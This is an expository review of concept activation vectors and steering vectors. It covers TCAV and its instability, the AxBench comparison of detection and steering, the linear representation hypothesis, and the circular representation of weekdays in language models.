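In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether image classifiers rely on concepts people can name, such as stripes when recognising a zebra. The user supplies pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures. In some experiments, 30 concept pictures from a search engine were enough. A linear classifier is then trained to separate the activations that the two sets produce at one layer. The concept activation vector v is the normal to this classifier's decision boundary, scaled to length 1.

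If f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and h is the zebra score that the remaining layers compute from it, the sensitivity of that score to stripes is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

S is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations start to move along v. If the gradient ∇h is (0.6, −0.2) and v is (0.8, 0.6), then S = 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, so a step of 0.1 along v would raise the score by about 0.036. The formula describes the effect of adding a tiny multiple of v to the activations, and it doesn't predict what a large step would do.

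Kim and colleagues summarise a whole class with the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors"), which is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. A TCAV score near 1 means that moving towards stripes almost always raises the zebra score, and 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. The size of S doesn't affect the TCAV score, so a concept that raised every picture's zebra score by a trivial amount would also get a 1.

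A vector computed from random pictures can also score far from 0.5. If the gradients for all zebra pictures pointed in nearly the same direction, a random vector would raise the zebra score for almost all of them or for almost none. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the concept vector many times, typically 500, with a new set of random pictures each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. Passing the test shows that the effect is consistent, but not that it is important. For example, an average of 0.52 would pass if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs.

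The method confirmed that red mattered for recognizing fire engines, and stripes for recognizing zebras, in two widely used classifiers. The vectors also revealed biases in the example pictures. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits. White's smile vector similarly included femininity because of a bias in CelebA.

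### Vectors that settle and scores that do not

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) point out in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that one run of the method may give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5. They kept the concept pictures fixed and proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Experiments with images, text and tables were consistent with this result.

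The TCAV score often failed to stabilize even when the vector did. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to pictures whose sensitivity is at or near zero, because the score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is 0.01 and the random error in measuring it is 1/√N. With 300 random pictures, the most they used in their main experiments, the error is still almost six times the sensitivity, so the measured sign is close to random. They recommend averaging many modest runs to get a stable score, and using a mean difference computed from as many random pictures as possible to get a stable vector.

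Using more random pictures can't correct a bad choice of concept pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept, computed from different collections, had a low cosine similarity. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that vectors from different layers can lead to conflicting conclusions, and that a vector can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. Position matters because many layers have separate numbers for each part of the picture. If the stripes in the examples are always on the left, the vector will mostly involve the numbers for the left side. This is less of a problem for centred portraits, where the mouth is always in about the same place.

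### Testing a smile detector with edited faces

A small change in a classifier's activations may not correspond to any real picture. Editing the picture itself avoids this problem. Denton and colleagues did this with GAN faces, which they changed along the vectors for attributes other than smiling and then used to test a smile classifier.

The classifier was right on 89% of CelebA photographs, but its error rates differed between people with and without heavy makeup. It labeled 19% of unsmiling people with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12% of those without. It missed 4% of smiles among people with heavy makeup and 10% among everyone else. These figures don't prove that makeup affects the classifier, because people who wear heavy makeup also differ in other ways.

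The edited faces provide a more direct test. Denton and colleagues computed each vector from 800 codes with the property and 800 without, and moved random faces by up to one unit along it. The GAN's codes are standard Gaussian, so this is only one standard deviation, a mild edit. If f is the classifier's smile score, G the generator and d the edit, the average effect is the mean of

f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

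over many random codes z. They also counted how often the verdict changed from "not smiling" to "smiling" and the reverse, because the two can cancel out. If 10% of faces changed in each direction, the average verdict would stay the same although the classifier had changed its answer for one face in five.

The smile score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and faces near the classifier's threshold were the most sensitive. In several example pictures, the classification flipped although the mouth looked nearly identical. The researchers judged this by eye and left a larger study with human judges for later. The makeup vector also sometimes changed the hair or a beard, so a flipped classification shows that something other than the mouth affected the classifier, but not necessarily the makeup.

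### Adding a vector to a language model

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, called an activation, for every token of the text. Researchers steer the model by adding a concept vector to these activations while the model writes. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual steering method on Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from 2023.

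They used 36 sets of questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. Every question x comes with an answer y⁺ that shows the behaviour and an answer y⁻ that does not. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "yes" as y⁺ and "no" as y⁻. The program records the activations a at layer 13 for each answer and averages the differences over 250 questions:

s = average of [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

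Both terms contain the same question, so subtracting them cancels most of the question's content, just as a visitor's identity mostly cancelled when White subtracted two photographs of the same person. To steer the model, the program adds αs at the same layer, usually with α = 1. Braun and colleagues then measured how much the model's preference for y⁺ over y⁻ changed on 500 other questions.

On average, the preference moved in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions it moved in the opposite direction. In individual sets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

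Vectors computed from different random samples of 200 to 500 questions had cosines above 0.99 with each other, so more examples would not have helped much. Changing how the prompts were constructed altered the vectors far more, with cosines as low as 0.07 for the same questions. Yet these vectors steered about equally well on average, so there may be no single correct vector for a behaviour.

Steering worked best when the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. Suppose three questions have the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). Their mean is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89 with (2, 1) and (2, −1) but points in the opposite direction from (−1, 0). A longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), tested whether differences of very unequal length caused unreliable steering, and concluded that inconsistent direction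 was the main cause.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the search for examples. The user describes a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and a language model writes questions and pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations for the two sets of answers. The researchers used these vectors to predict from a prompt how strongly a trait would appear in the answer, and to strengthen or suppress the trait.

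### A good detector can be a poor control

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared reading and writing the same 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, a Google model from 2024. For each concept, another language model generated 72 examples with it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary answers served as examples without it.

For reading, the researchers measured AUROC on new texts. For writing, a language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent, with a separate grade for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The researchers tried 14 step sizes for each concept, chose the best on half of the test instructions and reported results on the other half.

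| Method | Reading (AUROC) | Writing (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Normal of a linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| One vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the normal worked equally well for detection, but the mean difference was more than twice as good for steering. This fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that, in image classifiers, the normal separates examples well but describes what the concept adds less accurately.

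A program that counts words and doesn't use Gemma's activations did almost as well on the reading test as the best vectors. The test was therefore easy, and a high AUROC on it is weak evidence that the model has a direction for the concept.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked far better than adding a mean difference, especially in the larger model. Over the two layers tested, the average score for prompting rose from 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the score for the mean difference stayed at 0.24. Larger steps also made the answers follow the user's instruction less. The vector trained for both tasks did much better than the mean difference, which suggests that part of the problem is how researchers find the direction rather than the use of a direction itself.

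Sparse autoencoders have since steered models better than they did in *AxBench*. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. Nobody has to name the concepts in advance, but someone must then work out what each vector represents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to choose and name the vectors, and reached nearly the same steering score as LoRA on the same test. The low score in *AxBench* therefore came at least partly from picking the wrong vectors. Choosing vectors by how well they detect a concept had not helped in *AxBench*, where it gave a score of 0.157 instead of 0.165.

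### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea behind all these methods is that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of this idea. In the subspace version, pairs such as king and queen, or man and woman, all differ along the same line. In the measurement version, a linear formula can detect the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

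They proved how the three are related at a language model's output. The model turns the text so far into a vector c, and has a vector u for every word it could write next. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(c·u), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = c · (u_queen − u_king)

If the difference for every such pair is a positive multiple of one vector g, then the log odds of the female word are proportional to c·g for every pair, so c·g measures the concept.

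Changing gender requires a different vector from g, the vector used to read it, even in a model where every version of the hypothesis holds exactly. Adding a vector s to c changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to s·g. To avoid also switching the language from English to French, s must be perpendicular to f, the corresponding vector for French. If g = (1, 0.5) and f = (0, 1), then adding s = (1, 0) changes only gender. Adding g would also make French words more likely, because g·f = 0.5.

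Park and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, C⁻¹g is a suitable s, where C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. They also show that angles between the original vectors have no fixed meaning. Multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix, and adjusting c to compensate, changes the angles but leaves every probability the same.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, stress that these proofs apply only to the last layer, where the formula for the probabilities holds. Most steering is done in much earlier layers. They also distinguish a strong hypothesis that all the concepts a model uses are directions, which a single counterexample would refute, from a weak hypothesis that some are, which hardly anything could refute. They conclude that a testable claim must specify the model, the layer, the concept and the examples.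 *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations are counted as the same.

Whether researchers find a direction can depend on which concept they look for. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers used to predict from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Classifiers that predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99% of the time. Researchers had missed the model's direction for the pieces because they were looking for color instead of ownership.

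### Days of the week on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. In several small language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months.

If the days of the week lie on a circle, no fixed vector can represent "one day later". The step from each day to the next has the same length but is turned by 360/7, or about 51, degrees from the one before. Seven steps lead back to the start, so they add up to zero, and their average, the mean-difference vector for "one day later", is also zero.

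To find out whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems. The researchers then moved the activations from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying all of the layer's activations from a problem about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the weekday problems, so finding a circle in a model's activations does not prove that the model can calculate with it.

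One reply is that this is still a simple linear account, with two dimensions instead of one. Engels and colleagues agree that the circle lies in a flat plane, and call it non-linear only in the sense that it doesn't fit on a single line. To move one day later, you rotate by 51 degrees, which means multiplying by a fixed 2-by-2 matrix instead of adding a fixed vector. This description is nearly as short as the earlier one, and it works for every day.

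It is less clear how much of the plane is meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activations slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle also encoded the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). Clock times moved a day by at most 6 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance along a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The hour therefore has its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the days.

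Steering around the circle at an early layer also changed the model's output unevenly, hardly at all near each day and quickly in between. This suggests seven separate states more than a continuous scale. There are only seven days, so a graded property such as the width of a smile need not behave this way.

Straight vectors still work between particular days. Gupta and colleagues took thousands of passages from the web that ended in a weekday and replaced it with each of the other six. The activations for any one day varied widely from passage to passage, but most of this variation was a shift common to all seven days. Subtracting this shift reduced the spread from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. Neighbouring days are about 0.9 of the radius apart. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is therefore similar in very different sentences, although the vector from Thursday to Friday points in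 a different direction.
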